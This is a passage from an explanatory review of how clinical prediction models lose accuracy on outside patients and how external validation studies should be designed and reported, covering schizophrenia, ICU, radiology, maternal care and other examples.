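Balanced accuracy fell by 0.12 between the training patients and held-out patients from the same trial, and by a further 0.06 on patients from another trial. The first drop, two thirds of the total, is ordinary overfitting, because differences between trials can't explain it. The second drop was smaller, but it removed more than half of the models' advantage over guessing, since their accuracy of 0.60 on held-out patients was only 0.10 better than guessing. Even that 0.60 is probably a little high, because the researchers used the same cross-validation to choose the penalties.

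The pattern was the same with three other definitions of improvement, and with random forests in place of the elastic net.

### Different patients or too many predictors

Chekroud and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People with a diagnosis of schizophrenia may differ too much from one trial to the next, for instance in how long they have been ill. The trials may also have collected too little data or the wrong kind. They recorded nothing about patients' social circumstances, which predicted outcomes in an earlier study of first-episode psychosis. Finally, the outcome may depend on the setting, such as how a trial recruits and treats its patients. A model trained on one trial can't learn the effect of something that is the same for everyone in it.

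The study's results count against some of this, because models failed even between the most similar trials. The three pairs of trials in which models beat chance all came from the three trials of adults aged 18 and over, but this pattern did not hold consistently under the other definitions of improvement. Large companies had run the trials to common standards, so the settings probably differed less than two ordinary clinics would.

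A simpler explanation may be that the models had too many predictors for the amount of data. Only 24 of the older adults went into remission, and the model for that trial had 217 predictors. Even the largest pool of four trials had only 493 remissions, or 2.3 per predictor. With an expected *R*² of 0.1, the sample-size formula of Riley and colleagues gives a requirement of about 18,400 patients. That formula is for regression without penalties, so it doesn't strictly apply to an elastic net, but the shortfall is very large. Chekroud himself leaned towards this explanation in PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), saying that the programs were picking up the idiosyncrasies of small datasets. He compared such studies to phase 1 drug trials, which doctors know not to get excited about.

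Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*. They obtained 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive, including the original five, with four- or five-week outcomes for 4,634 patients. They mixed the patients and drew training and test sets at random, so differences between trials could not explain any failure. The sets were the same sizes as those Chekroud and colleagues had used for their pooled models. One group of models used 33 predictors: the 30 items of the symptom scale, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or placebo. Another group used the same 33 plus enough random numbers to match the original number of predictors.

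| | 33 predictors | 33 predictors plus random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Adding useless predictors was enough to lower balanced accuracy to the level that Chekroud and colleagues had reported. This doesn't prove that useless predictors caused their result, because their extra predictors were real measurements, some of which may have been informative. Their five pooled elastic-net results also fall within the range that Hieronymus and colleagues would expect from either version of the model, so they can't be used to tell the two versions apart.

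Hieronymus and colleagues provided better evidence by training a combination of five types of model on 17 trials and testing it on the 18th, leaving out each trial in turn. In 16 of the 18 tests, the result was within the range expected from a random split, so differences between trials seem to have mattered little. Balanced accuracy was 0.68 on three further trials that they had kept out of training and tuning. Those trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, which may have made the task easier.

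Hieronymus and colleagues do not consider 0.68 clinically useful. Part of it may be trivial, because patients whose symptoms are already close to the cut-off for remission are more likely to cross it. Predicting who will recover is also different from predicting whom a drug will help. Among patients with outcome data, 36.4% of those on an antipsychotic went into remission, but so did 31.1% of those on placebo. A psychiatrist choosing a treatment needs to know which patients would go into remission only with the drug.

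They also used simulated data to test how much a model could learn. With 50 useful predictors, 450 useless ones and 1,600 training patients, an elastic net achieved 93% of the best possible balanced accuracy when each useful predictor had a correlation of 0.15 with the outcome, and 41% when the correlation was 0.05. Strong predictors are easy to find even in small samples, so those still undiscovered in the data that trials routinely collect are probably weak. Joshua Gordon, then the outgoing director of America's National Institute of Mental Health, told PsychiatryOnline that he hoped computer tasks that measure particular mental functions would supply some of the missing information.

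*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) reports more success by other researchers, who trained models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission at three months was 62 to 69% within each group and 64 to 66% when each group's model was tested on the other. A version with only eight or nine variables reached 65%. Accuracy was modest but changed little between the groups, even though they were at different stages of illness. Chekroud and colleagues were right that cross-validation in one trial is weak evidence, but the claim that responses to antipsychotics depend too much on context to predict elsewhere now looks too strong.

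### How much accuracy models usually lose

Reviewers have measured the drop in several fields. In radiology, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 review by Yu and colleagues and adds a small review of its own. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* is a meta-analysis of models that warn of deterioration in intensive care. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review of models that predict a dangerous fall in body temperature during surgery.

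| Field | Evidence | Result on outside patients |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology (Yu and colleagues) | 86 algorithms | 81% did worse, and nearly a quarter lost 0.10 or more of AUROC |
| Intensive care | 82 studies that reported AUROC | Average loss of 0.037; 49.5% lost more than 0.05 and 5.5% gained more than 0.05 |
| Radiology (Suleman and colleagues) | 6 studies of CT and MRI | Median loss of about 0.03 |
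| Low temperature in surgery | 28 studies | Pooled AUROC of 0.76, against 0.84 in internal validation |

Models normally lose some performance on new patients, but a collapse to chance, as in the schizophrenia trials, is unusual. The averages are a poor guide to how any one model will perform. The intensive care results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, far more variation than chance would produce. The average loss of 0.037 is also smaller than the typical loss of about 0.05, probably because the statistical method gave little weight to extreme results.

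Suleman and colleagues reviewed six models, but only four had an AUROC for both kinds of test, so their median is based on four numbers. The review also contains mistakes, such as listing a model for nasopharynx scans as a prostate cancer detector. The surgical figures compare two groups of studies, not the same models in their original and new settings. According to Yesil, many of the surgical models also used measurements taken during an operation to predict events during that same operation.

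AUROC can hide much of the drop in a model's performance on new patients. One model in the review by Suleman and colleagues looks for neck fractures on CT. In a group of older trauma patients, its sensitivity was 86%, compared with 85% originally, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Among 1,000 patients without a fracture, that would raise the number of false alarms from 60 to 300.

Two studies of individual models found larger drops. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) took three neural networks trained on mammograms from Duke University and tested them on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a software company. The AUROC for telling malignant masses from benign ones fell by 0.12 on average. The test sets were small, with 49 women at Duke and 58 at Emory, and the confidence intervals overlapped,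 so the true drop could be much smaller.

The loss was clearer in classifying the edge of the mass, a task that feeds into the diagnosis. A spiky edge often means cancer and a smooth one usually does not. One of the networks had an AUROC of 0.95 for this task at Duke, 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 on the iCAD images. Its designers had built it to rely only on the mass, and at each site at least 92% of the area it relied on most was inside the region that the radiologists had marked. A model can evidently rely on the right part of an image and still misclassify it. One possible reason for the lower scores is that radiologists judge edges differently. A single radiologist had labelled all the training images, whereas the labels for the outside images came from each organisation's own records.

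In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) trained models for childhood appendicitis on 430 children in Regensburg and tested them on 301 in Düsseldorf. The random forest's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.85 for diagnosing appendicitis, from 0.94 to 0.85 for predicting surgery, and from 0.90 to 0.75 for identifying complicated appendicitis.

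The two hospitals recorded the same variables, but the values differed greatly. Staff in Regensburg could see the appendix on ultrasound in 64.5% of the recorded cases, compared with 24.3% in Düsseldorf. Surgeons operated on 38.4% of the children in Regensburg and 80.5% in Düsseldorf. A model that predicts surgery is partly predicting local surgeons' preferences, so its loss of accuracy was to be expected. The researchers then retrained the models on all the Regensburg data and 80% of the Düsseldorf data and tested them on the remaining 60 or so children. The AUROC rose slightly to 0.87 for diagnosis, did not rise for severity, and fell to 0.83 for surgery. The test included too few children for these changes to mean much, but retraining plainly did not restore the original accuracy.

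### From one country to another

Few tests use data from poorer countries. Of the 84 externally validated studies in the intensive care review, 77 used American data. The rest of the data came from Europe, China, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Japan and Iran, and none came from Africa or Latin America.

In *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, Yesil (2026) summarises a study from the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*. Researchers trained a combination of several models on public Asian datasets to identify high-risk pregnancies from simple measurements such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. When they tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria, its AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.865. With specificity fixed at 80%, it would have missed about 4% of high-risk women in the original data and about 25% in Nigeria.

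An AUROC of 0.865 would still be respectable for many purposes, but calibration was much worse, with the average gap between predicted risk and the actual share of high-risk women rising from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points. Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.581, with a confidence interval that included 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The model also wrongly flagged two thirds of the women in this group who were not at high risk. A clinic that checked only the overall AUROC would have missed this. Recalibration helped, and plain logistic regression lost less performance than the more complex combination.

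The choice of training data mattered about as much as the move to Nigeria. Models trained on one of the public datasets had an AUROC of 0.920 there, and models trained on another had 0.816. The researchers also removed 1,987 duplicate records from the public data, which left 1,524. Duplicates cause data leakage if they stay in, which may be one reason for very high scores on this kind of data.

A test in Ghana went worse. The model in *Predicting complications in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* estimates the risk that a baby will die when the mother has high blood pressure. Its AUROC in Ghana was 0.52 (confidence interval 0.44 to 0.59), so it was no better than guessing. The researchers list differences in patients, care and record-keeping, as well as faults in the original model, as possible reasons, but their data can't show which of these were responsible.

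A model's performance can fall as much within one country as between countries. The appendicitis model lost 0.11 of AUROC for diagnosis between two cities in Germany, slightly more than the pregnancy model lost between Asia and Nigeria. The Nigerian study also does not directly test moving models from rich countries to poor ones, because its training data did not come from rich countries.

### Models that kept their accuracy

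Delirium, a sudden state of confusion, is common among older hospital patients, and staff often miss it. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York built a model that estimates the risk from health records and clinicians' notes. A study in *JAMA Network Open*, summarised in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026), tested the model without retraining at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside. The patients there were older and differed in race, reasons for admission and rates of dementia. The AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.94 at the first hospital. About a quarter of the patients the model flagged had delirium, a slightly higher share than at the first hospital.

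This is a good result, but the hospitals belong to the same health system, so they may well share software and note-taking habits. The model was also in live use, which can make it look more accurate than it is. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction, Leading to Better Health Outcomes* (2025), an alert sends a specially trained team to assess the patient. If the team examines mainly flagged patients, it will find delirium mainly in them, and any case it misses among the others will count as a correct prediction. After the second hospital began using the model, the monthly share of patients with recorded delirium rose from 9% to 20%, so the number of recorded cases depends on how hard staff look for them.

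Other delirium models have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* (2026) describes one for older intensive care patients whose AUROC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on an outside dataset. Another, for surgical patients, reached 0.86 in a small prospective test. A third did well at an outside hospital, but only after it was retrained on that hospital's data, so its result does not show that the original model transferred.

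For the models that held up, the hospitals or trials usually measured the predictors and the outcome in the same way. The random forest that Ren and colleagues moved from McLean to Massachusetts General without losing accuracy also stayed within one health system, and the 21 schizophrenia trials that Hieronymus and colleagues used all tested the same two drugs and rated symptoms on one scale. But common measurement isn't enough, because the models in the original schizophrenia study failed even though its five trials also shared a scale.

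Models also do better at new hospitals when the prediction is easier. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) tested several neural networks at outside hospitals, varying how far ahead they had to predict. At one hospital, a network's AUROC was 0.864 with no lead time, 0.761 at 48 hours and 0.631 at 72 hours. The signs of an injury already under way are probably much the same everywhere. Early signs are weaker, and more of the prediction has to come from local patterns of care. Another network's AUROC fell less, though, from 0.818 with no lead time to 0.759 at 72 hours.

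Simpler models do not reliably perform better on new patients. Logistic regression transferred best in Nigeria, but in the kidney study neural networks scored at least 0.956 on records from a Boston hospital and boosted trees only 0.686. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (2026), a review of 29 studies, found that more complex models were not consistently more transportable. The ratio of patients to predictors is a more plausible factor, since the schizophrenia models improved so much with fewer predictors. All these common features come from a handful of models examined after their results were known, so they are better treated as guesses to test than as rules for choosing a model.

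### How publication and easy test sets distort the picture

Most models are never tested on outside patients. In intensive care, 84 of 572 studies included an external test, although the share rose from 7% of studies published in 2018 to 24% in 2022. *The Predictive Value of Machine Learning for Postoperative Delirium in Cardiac Surgery* (2026) pooled 20 validation results, only one of them external. That result was 0.75, lower than the averages for random splits (0.79) and cross-validation (0.85), but a single study can't establish a trend. Hospitals start using some models before outsiders publish a test. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites an AUROC of 0.63 for the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals had already installed.

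Published tests may understate how much performance models lose at new hospitals, because developers can choose not to publish bad results. Suppose that 50 models lose 0.02 of AUROC at a new hospital and another 50 lose 0.12, for an average loss of 0.07. If developers publish all of the good results and only ten of the bad ones, the average published loss will be about 0.04. The intensive care reviewers saw no obvious publication bias in their data. This is somewhat reassuring, but missing studies are hard to detect when the published results vary as much as these did.

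Other choices make the drop look larger than it is. When a study had tried several algorithms, the same reviewers recorded the one that did best in internal validation, and the best score tends to be partly luck. So some of the measured drop would also have appeared in new patients from the original hospital, as it did in the schizophrenia trials.

Two public American databases appeared in 70 of the 84 intensive care studies, and 36 studies used no other data. Developing a model on one of these databases and testing it on the other provides little evidence of how well it would work in other countries.

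A test set can also be easy because of the patients in it. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.75 when distinguishing people who have a disease from other hospital patients with similar complaints. If researchers replace half of those other patients with healthy volunteers, whom the model always scores lower than people with the disease, the AUROC rises to 0.875 (the average of 0.75 and 1), even though the model is no better. Including patients who are already obviously ill has a similar effect on a model meant to give early warning. Patient mixes like these could explain why some models seemed to improve at a new hospital, and they can just as easily hide a real drop in performance.

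Even a test on a fair set of patients can mislead if the researchers report only AUROC. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, the models' AUROC generally fell only slightly at a new hospital, much like the average in the intensive care review. The organisers also scored each model on whether its warnings came at a useful time, from 12 hours before sepsis began to 3 hours after. By that measure, using the models at the new hospital was worse than making no predictions.

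## How to carry out an external validation, and what it can establish

Many of the tests in the previous section were hard to interpret because they included too few patients, reported only AUROC, or used whatever records were available, whether or not those patients resembled the ones the model was meant for. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives steps for designing better tests, which apply equally to regression formulas and neural networks.

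### Fixing the model and its use

The researchers first need the exact model that a hospital would use, including its weights and its rule for filling in missing values. Most developers don't provide this rule, so the researchers may have to try several and report how much the choice affects the results. They must not refit the model to the new patients.

Evaluators should also choose the threshold before they see any results, because picking the best one afterwards lets chance inflate the results, just as picking the best of many models does. Riley and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold with clinicians and patients, and using a range of thresholds if opinions differ.

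Finally, the researchers write down the model's intended patients and use, which its developers should have settled at the start. Many teams skip this step. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a review in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the model's intended population. The studies that named a setting all named a specialist or academic centre. One of their models severely overestimated risk when researchers applied it in ordinary hospitals.

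### Choosing the patients

The safest sample is every eligible patient over a fixed period. This includes patients with blurred scans, missing blood tests or an uncertain diagnosis, whom researchers are often tempted to leave out. The model will be used on such patients, and their outcomes are often the hardest to predict. Existing research databases can also exclude some groups. UK Biobank, a large British health study, recruited people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its data would leave doubt about how a model performs in anyone younger or older.

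Whoever decides whether a patient had the outcome should not know what the model predicted. Even then, the labels may be unreliable. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in the same 100 chest X-rays. All seven agreed on only 52, so a model's measured accuracy could depend a lot on which radiologist supplied the labels.

Comparing patients who are alike can also reveal shortcuts. The hip-fracture classifier from the first section had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random split. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they also matched them on factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the order. An external validation with enough patients can include the same check.

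### How many patients to include

If a model detects 18 of 20 cases, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the model might miss anywhere from about 3% to 30% of cases. If it detects 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. Where 4% of patients have the condition, a study needs about 500 patients to include 20 cases and about 5,000 to include 200.

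Measuring calibration usually requires more patients than measuring AUROC. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, illustrate this with a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. They simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each, and generated the outcomes so that every predicted risk was correct. Across the studies, the estimated actual risk ranged from about 60% to 100% for patients with a predicted risk of 90%, and from about 0% to 30% for those with a predicted risk below 5%. A team that ran only one of these studies could easily have concluded that a perfectly calibrated model was badly calibrated.

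A traditional rule requires at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the number from the expected outcome rate, the expected AUROC, the spread of predicted risks and the precision that the researchers want. For the covid-19 model, with an outcome rate of 43% and an AUROC of 0.77, they got:

| What the study should estimate precisely | Patients | Patients with the outcome |
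|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold | 407 | 175 |
| Ratio of observed to predicted cases | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 949 | 408 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients, or 999 if 5% are likely to have missing data. The target for the slope was a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide. Narrowing it to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients, for a fairly small gain in the precision of the calibration curve.

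### Reporting ranking and calibration

In their 2024 guide, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC, a smoothed calibration curve, the net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome. They advise against the F1 score for models that support medical decisions because it ignores true negatives, the patients correctly classified as not having the outcome.

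In part 2, Riley and colleagues show why one performance measure is not enough, using a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model was trained on 2,188 patients from a large trial, 135 of whom died, and tested on 38,642 others from the same trial. The AUROC was 0.81, and the number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted. But the calibration slope was 0.72, which means the predictions were too extreme. The calibration curve showed that predicted risks up to 15% were about right, and those above 20% were too high.

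The model was furthest off for patients with predicted risks above about 40%. Many researchers would have missed this, because they divide patients into ten equal groups and plot only the average of each. Here, nine groups had average predicted risks below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%, so the plot would have had no points above that.

The error may not matter much in practice. Riley and colleagues suggest that treatment decisions after a heart attack depend on risks of around 5% to 10%, where the model was accurate, and a doctor would probably treat a patient with a 30% risk much like one with a 40% risk. Researchers calculate a model's net benefit to find out whether its errors affect decisions.

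### Calculating net benefit

Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, after giving each false positive a weight that depends on the threshold:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

where

- *n* is the number of patients;
- TP is the number of true positives;
- FP is the number of false positives;
- *t* is the threshold, written as a proportion.

The threshold determines the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. At a threshold of 10%, up to nine false alarms are acceptable for every true case, so each false positive counts for 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, of a true positive.

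Suppose a model flags 280 of 1,000 patients at a 10% threshold, and 80 of those flagged have the condition. The net benefit is 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.111, or about 0.058. The 200 false positives cancel out about 22 true positives, so using the model is worth as much as finding 58 cases per 1,000 patients with no false positives.

That figure means little until researchers compare it with the alternatives. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone makes every patient with the condition a true positive and everyone else a false positive. If 120 of the 1,000 patients have the condition, the comparison at three thresholds might look like this (the counts are invented):

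| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 115 | 700 | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| 10% | 80 | 200 | 0.058 | 0.022 |
| 25% | 40 | 45 | 0.025 | −0.173 |

At the 10% threshold, the model's net benefit is 0.036 higher than that of treating everyone, equivalent to finding 36 more cases per 1,000 patients with no more false alarms. At 2%, the model is slightly worse than treating everyone. It leaves out 185 patients, 5 of whom have the condition. That is 2.7% of the group, so a doctor who treats at 2% would want to treat all of them. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds.

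At every threshold, the heart attack model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone, and its net benefit was positive at all thresholds below 44%. Riley and colleagues also tested a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. At thresholds below 38%, it was no better than treating everyone, so a doctor who would offer treatment at a 20% risk would gain nothing from using it.

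Net benefit is calculated from records and assumes that staff act on every alert. Hospitals can check that assumption only by using the model.

### Reporting each site and subgroup

An average over several hospitals can hide large failures at some of them. Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a model for predicting death from covid-19 that was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77. The 95% prediction interval, the estimated range in which a new site's AUROC is likely to fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87.

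Calibration varied much more. On average, deaths were 65% of the number the model predicted, with a prediction interval from 23% to 189%. At a new hospital, the model might predict more than four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many. A confidence interval for the average would not show this range, because it narrows as researchers add sites, however much the sites differ.

Researchers should report results by sex, age and ethnic group, but few studies are large enough to do so precisely. If a study has 200 patients with the outcome and 20 of them belong to one ethnic group, the sensitivity for that group is based on only those 20, and its confidence interval is nearly 30 percentage points wide. A study of this size could fail to detect a large difference between groups, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that a model is fair.

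### Whether a model is ever validated

Because results vary so much, researchers disagree about what a good external validation shows. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated. Patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time, so each study only describes performance in one place and period. Even good results at dozens of sites would not guarantee a good result at the next. The group wants researchers to spend less effort developing new models and more effort repeatedly testing promising ones.

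They also question some journals' rule that a paper presenting a new model must include an external validation, because authors can satisfy it by reporting one favourable result. They see no scientific basis for calling a model validated once its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8. Collins and colleagues add that readers may wrongly take "validated" to mean that a model is approved for use on patients.

A hospital still has to decide whether to use a model, and no amount of evidence can make it certain that the model will work. Riley and colleagues take the more practical view that a model is more likely to work in untested places the more often it has worked in varied ones. A prediction interval expresses this well. If a model's performance would be acceptable at every point in the interval, a hospital has good reason to try it. The covid-19 model would fail this test because its interval for the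 number of deaths includes errors that no hospital could accept.

### Replacing external validation with local tests

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose replacing external validation with repeated local validation. A hospital would test a model on its own past records, then run it on current patients without using its predictions in their care, adjust it if necessary, and repeat the tests for as long as it used the model. Technology companies already monitor and update their models in this way.

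Their best argument concerns models that rely on how a hospital works, for example on when doctors order tests. They say that if a model for predicting readmission worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, we would have to ask how, since the patients, care and record-keeping are so different. If a model relies on such practices, its results in one city are no reason to trust or reject it in another.

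Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, based on data from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. The company then announced that it would fit the new version to each hospital's patients.

But local validation can't do everything that external validation does. A hospital has to choose a model before it can test it, and for some conditions there are hundreds. Results from elsewhere can rule out most of them with little work. Without published results, every hospital would have to test the same bad models itself.

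Small hospitals would also struggle to run the tests, which require usable records, someone to analyse them, and enough cases. Suppose a hospital admits 2,000 relevant patients a year and 2% of them develop the condition. At 40 cases a year, it will need five years to reach 200, by which time its patients and treatments may have changed. If it tests the model every year and the model detects 36 of the 40 cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 77% to 96%. The hospital could easily miss a real decline from one year to the next, or drop a good model because of a chance dip.

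Youssef and colleagues reply that access to past records should become normal, that hospitals without them can start with a silent trial, and that even a small amount of local data can help to adjust a model. A small amount of data can help with simple adjustments, but using it for larger ones is risky. Retraining on 40 cases risks the overfitting described earlier, and the hospital would need different patients to test the retrained model.

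A small test can still catch large errors. Suppose the covid-19 model predicts 40 deaths among a hospital's next 200 patients and 26 occur. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 0.65, with a confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.92, so the hospital can be fairly sure that the predictions are too high on average. It can correct the average by changing one number, the model's intercept. But 200 patients are far too few to show whether the model is wrong for particular kinds of patient, so the hospital has to rely on larger studies elsewhere for that.

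### Testing in the intended population

In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue that testing a model on patients like those it is meant for matters more than whether the test is external. Their example is T-MACS, a model built in Manchester to diagnose heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain.

If a Manchester hospital had built the model for its own use, a careful internal validation on a large sample might be enough, and a test in Australia would add little. If a London hospital wanted to use it, someone would have to test it in London. Before it was used throughout Britain, researchers would have to test it at many British hospitals. If its performance varied little between them, the remaining hospitals could have some confidence in it without each running a full study.

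When a hospital can't run its own test, Sperrin and colleagues recommend describing how its patients differ from those in the closest available study, a difference they call a validation gap. The hospital can then recalculate the study's results for its own mix of patients. For example, if a model does worse in patients with diabetes, a hospital with many such patients should give their results more weight. This approach would spare many small hospitals the testing that Youssef and colleagues would have them do.

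Youssef and colleagues object that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients may have very different equipment and routines. Reweighting can't correct for those differences. Sperrin and colleagues also acknowledge that a hospital always uses a model on later patients than those in the test. An internal validation from 2022 can't show how a model performs in 2026, even at the hospital that built it.

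The dispute is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local test before a hospital starts using a model, and Youssef and colleagues accept that external validation builds confidence about the population it covers. They disagree mainly about how far a hospital can rely on results from other places, which is partly an empirical question.

### When a good result predicts the next one

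Two studies from 2026 tried to measure this. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) used records from six academic centres in America, Europe and Japan, all for patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models at each centre to predict whether the cancer would return within five years and tested them at the others, keeping patients who had chemotherapy after surgery separate from those who did not.

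Pairs of centres that differed more in their patients' characteristics and outcomes tended to have a larger calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual risk). The rank correlation between difference and error was 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy.

Models trained on surgery-only patients at Johns Hopkins, in Baltimore, had an average error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 0.35 in Graz, in Austria. After five years, 22% of the Johns Hopkins patients were free of cancer, compared with 25% in Rotterdam, 24% in Yokohama and 62% in Graz. If the researchers had tested the models only in Rotterdam and Yokohama, they would have had successful external validations on two continents and no sign that the models would fail in Graz.

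The difference in five-year outcomes predicted the calibration error at least as well as the more elaborate measure (correlations of 0.80 and 0.74, respectively). This is partly arithmetic, because a model's average error can't be smaller than the difference between the average predicted risk and the actual rate. A model that predicts recurrence in about three quarters of patients will be poorly calibrated where the cancer returns in 38%. Adjusting the intercept would remove much of the error. The finding is still useful, because a hospital that lacks the data for a full validation may know its recurrence rate and can use it to choose among published models.

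But a similar outcome rate doesn't make a model useful. The models from Graz were well calibrated for surgery-only patients in Cleveland, another centre where the cancer returned less often. However, they predicted a risk of between 20% and 45% for nearly everyone, and using them was hardly better than treating everyone.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, compared individual patients instead of whole hospitals. They used data on 10,693 people who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at one of five Dutch hospitals. Of these patients, 3.3% died within 30 days. They trained a model on data from four hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test hospital once.

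To measure similarity, they trained a network called an autoencoder to compress each patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstruct the original. Its reconstructions are less accurate for unfamiliar kinds of patient, so the size of the error indicates how unusual a patient is. Developers can share such a network with other hospitals without sharing any patient records.

At four of the five hospitals, the model did worse than in internal validation. The researchers then gave more weight to patients who resembled those in the training data. The gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four, which suggests that the model was sound and the patients were different. It remained at the fourth, Hospital 5. Unrecorded differences in patients or care could explain that, as could a fault in the model, or chance, since Hospital 5 had only about 45 deaths.

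At every hospital, the prediction error was markedly higher for the least familiar patients. The researchers suggest that a hospital could withhold predictions for such patients, or adapt the model if it has many of them. Their measure of error, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death and 0 for survival). It tends to rise with the death rate even when the predicted risks are exactly right. If every patient in a group has a 3% risk of death and the model predicts exactly that, the expected score is 0.029. For a group with an 8% risk, it is 0.074. The higher score among unfamiliar patients could therefore reflect a higher death rate rather than less accurate risk predictions.

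Together, the two studies suggest that a good external result is most likely to recur at a hospital with a similar outcome rate and similar patients. Neither tested whether such a hospital could safely skip its own test. The evidence also conflicts, since the earlier study of mortality models at American hospitals found only a low correlation between the size of a shift and the loss of performance. For now, similarity is more useful for choosing which model to test first than for deciding whether to test at all.

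### What authors report and reviewers check

Hospitals can make these comparisons only if published studies describe their patients and methods. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for papers that build or test a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. It replaced a 2015 version written mainly for regression.

Authors of an external validation who follow the checklist state:

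- which patients the model is for, who will use it, and at what point in their care;
- where and when the data come from, and how well they represent those patients;
- how the test data differ from the training data in setting, eligibility, predictors and outcome;
- why the number of patients was sufficient;
- how they obtained the predictions, and whether they changed the model afterwards;
- the model's performance with confidence intervals, including in important subgroups, and any variation they examined between hospitals.

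They also say where to find the protocol, data and code, or that these are not available. The checklist covers only what authors disclose, so a paper can meet every requirement and still describe a poor study. For example, a paper would comply if it disclosed that its test had 12 cases and no calibration curve. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline (2025)* introduces a scoring system for measuring how completely papers report these items.

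Reviewers can judge the study itself with a separate tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which updates a 2019 version. They answer 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how the team tested it. The questions cover the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome, and the analysis. For the first three areas, reviewers also judge applicability, meaning whether the study's patients, predictors and outcome match their intended use. A well-conducted test at specialist centres could have a low risk of bias but still be a poor guide to how the model would perform at a small general hospital.

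*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* rated a whole test as high risk if any one area was high risk, and as low risk only if every area was low risk. This rule is cautious, but it puts a study with one moderate weakness in the same category as one with four serious weaknesses.

Reviewers can't apply the tool properly when papers leave out the relevant facts. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review, kept the 2019 version for this reason. Many of the papers it covered did not report how the developers had prevented leakage, chosen thresholds or checked calibration, and the reviewers expected ratings from the newer tool to mostly reflect this missing information rather than demonstrable bias.

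## Tests of language models on exams, simulated cases and members of the public

Unlike a risk score, a general-purpose language model is trained on text about every branch of medicine, and anyone can ask it about a disease without first collecting records of patients with that disease. It might therefore avoid many of the failures described so far. On difficult written cases, the best systems now outperform doctors by a wide margin.

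### Diagnosing a case step by step

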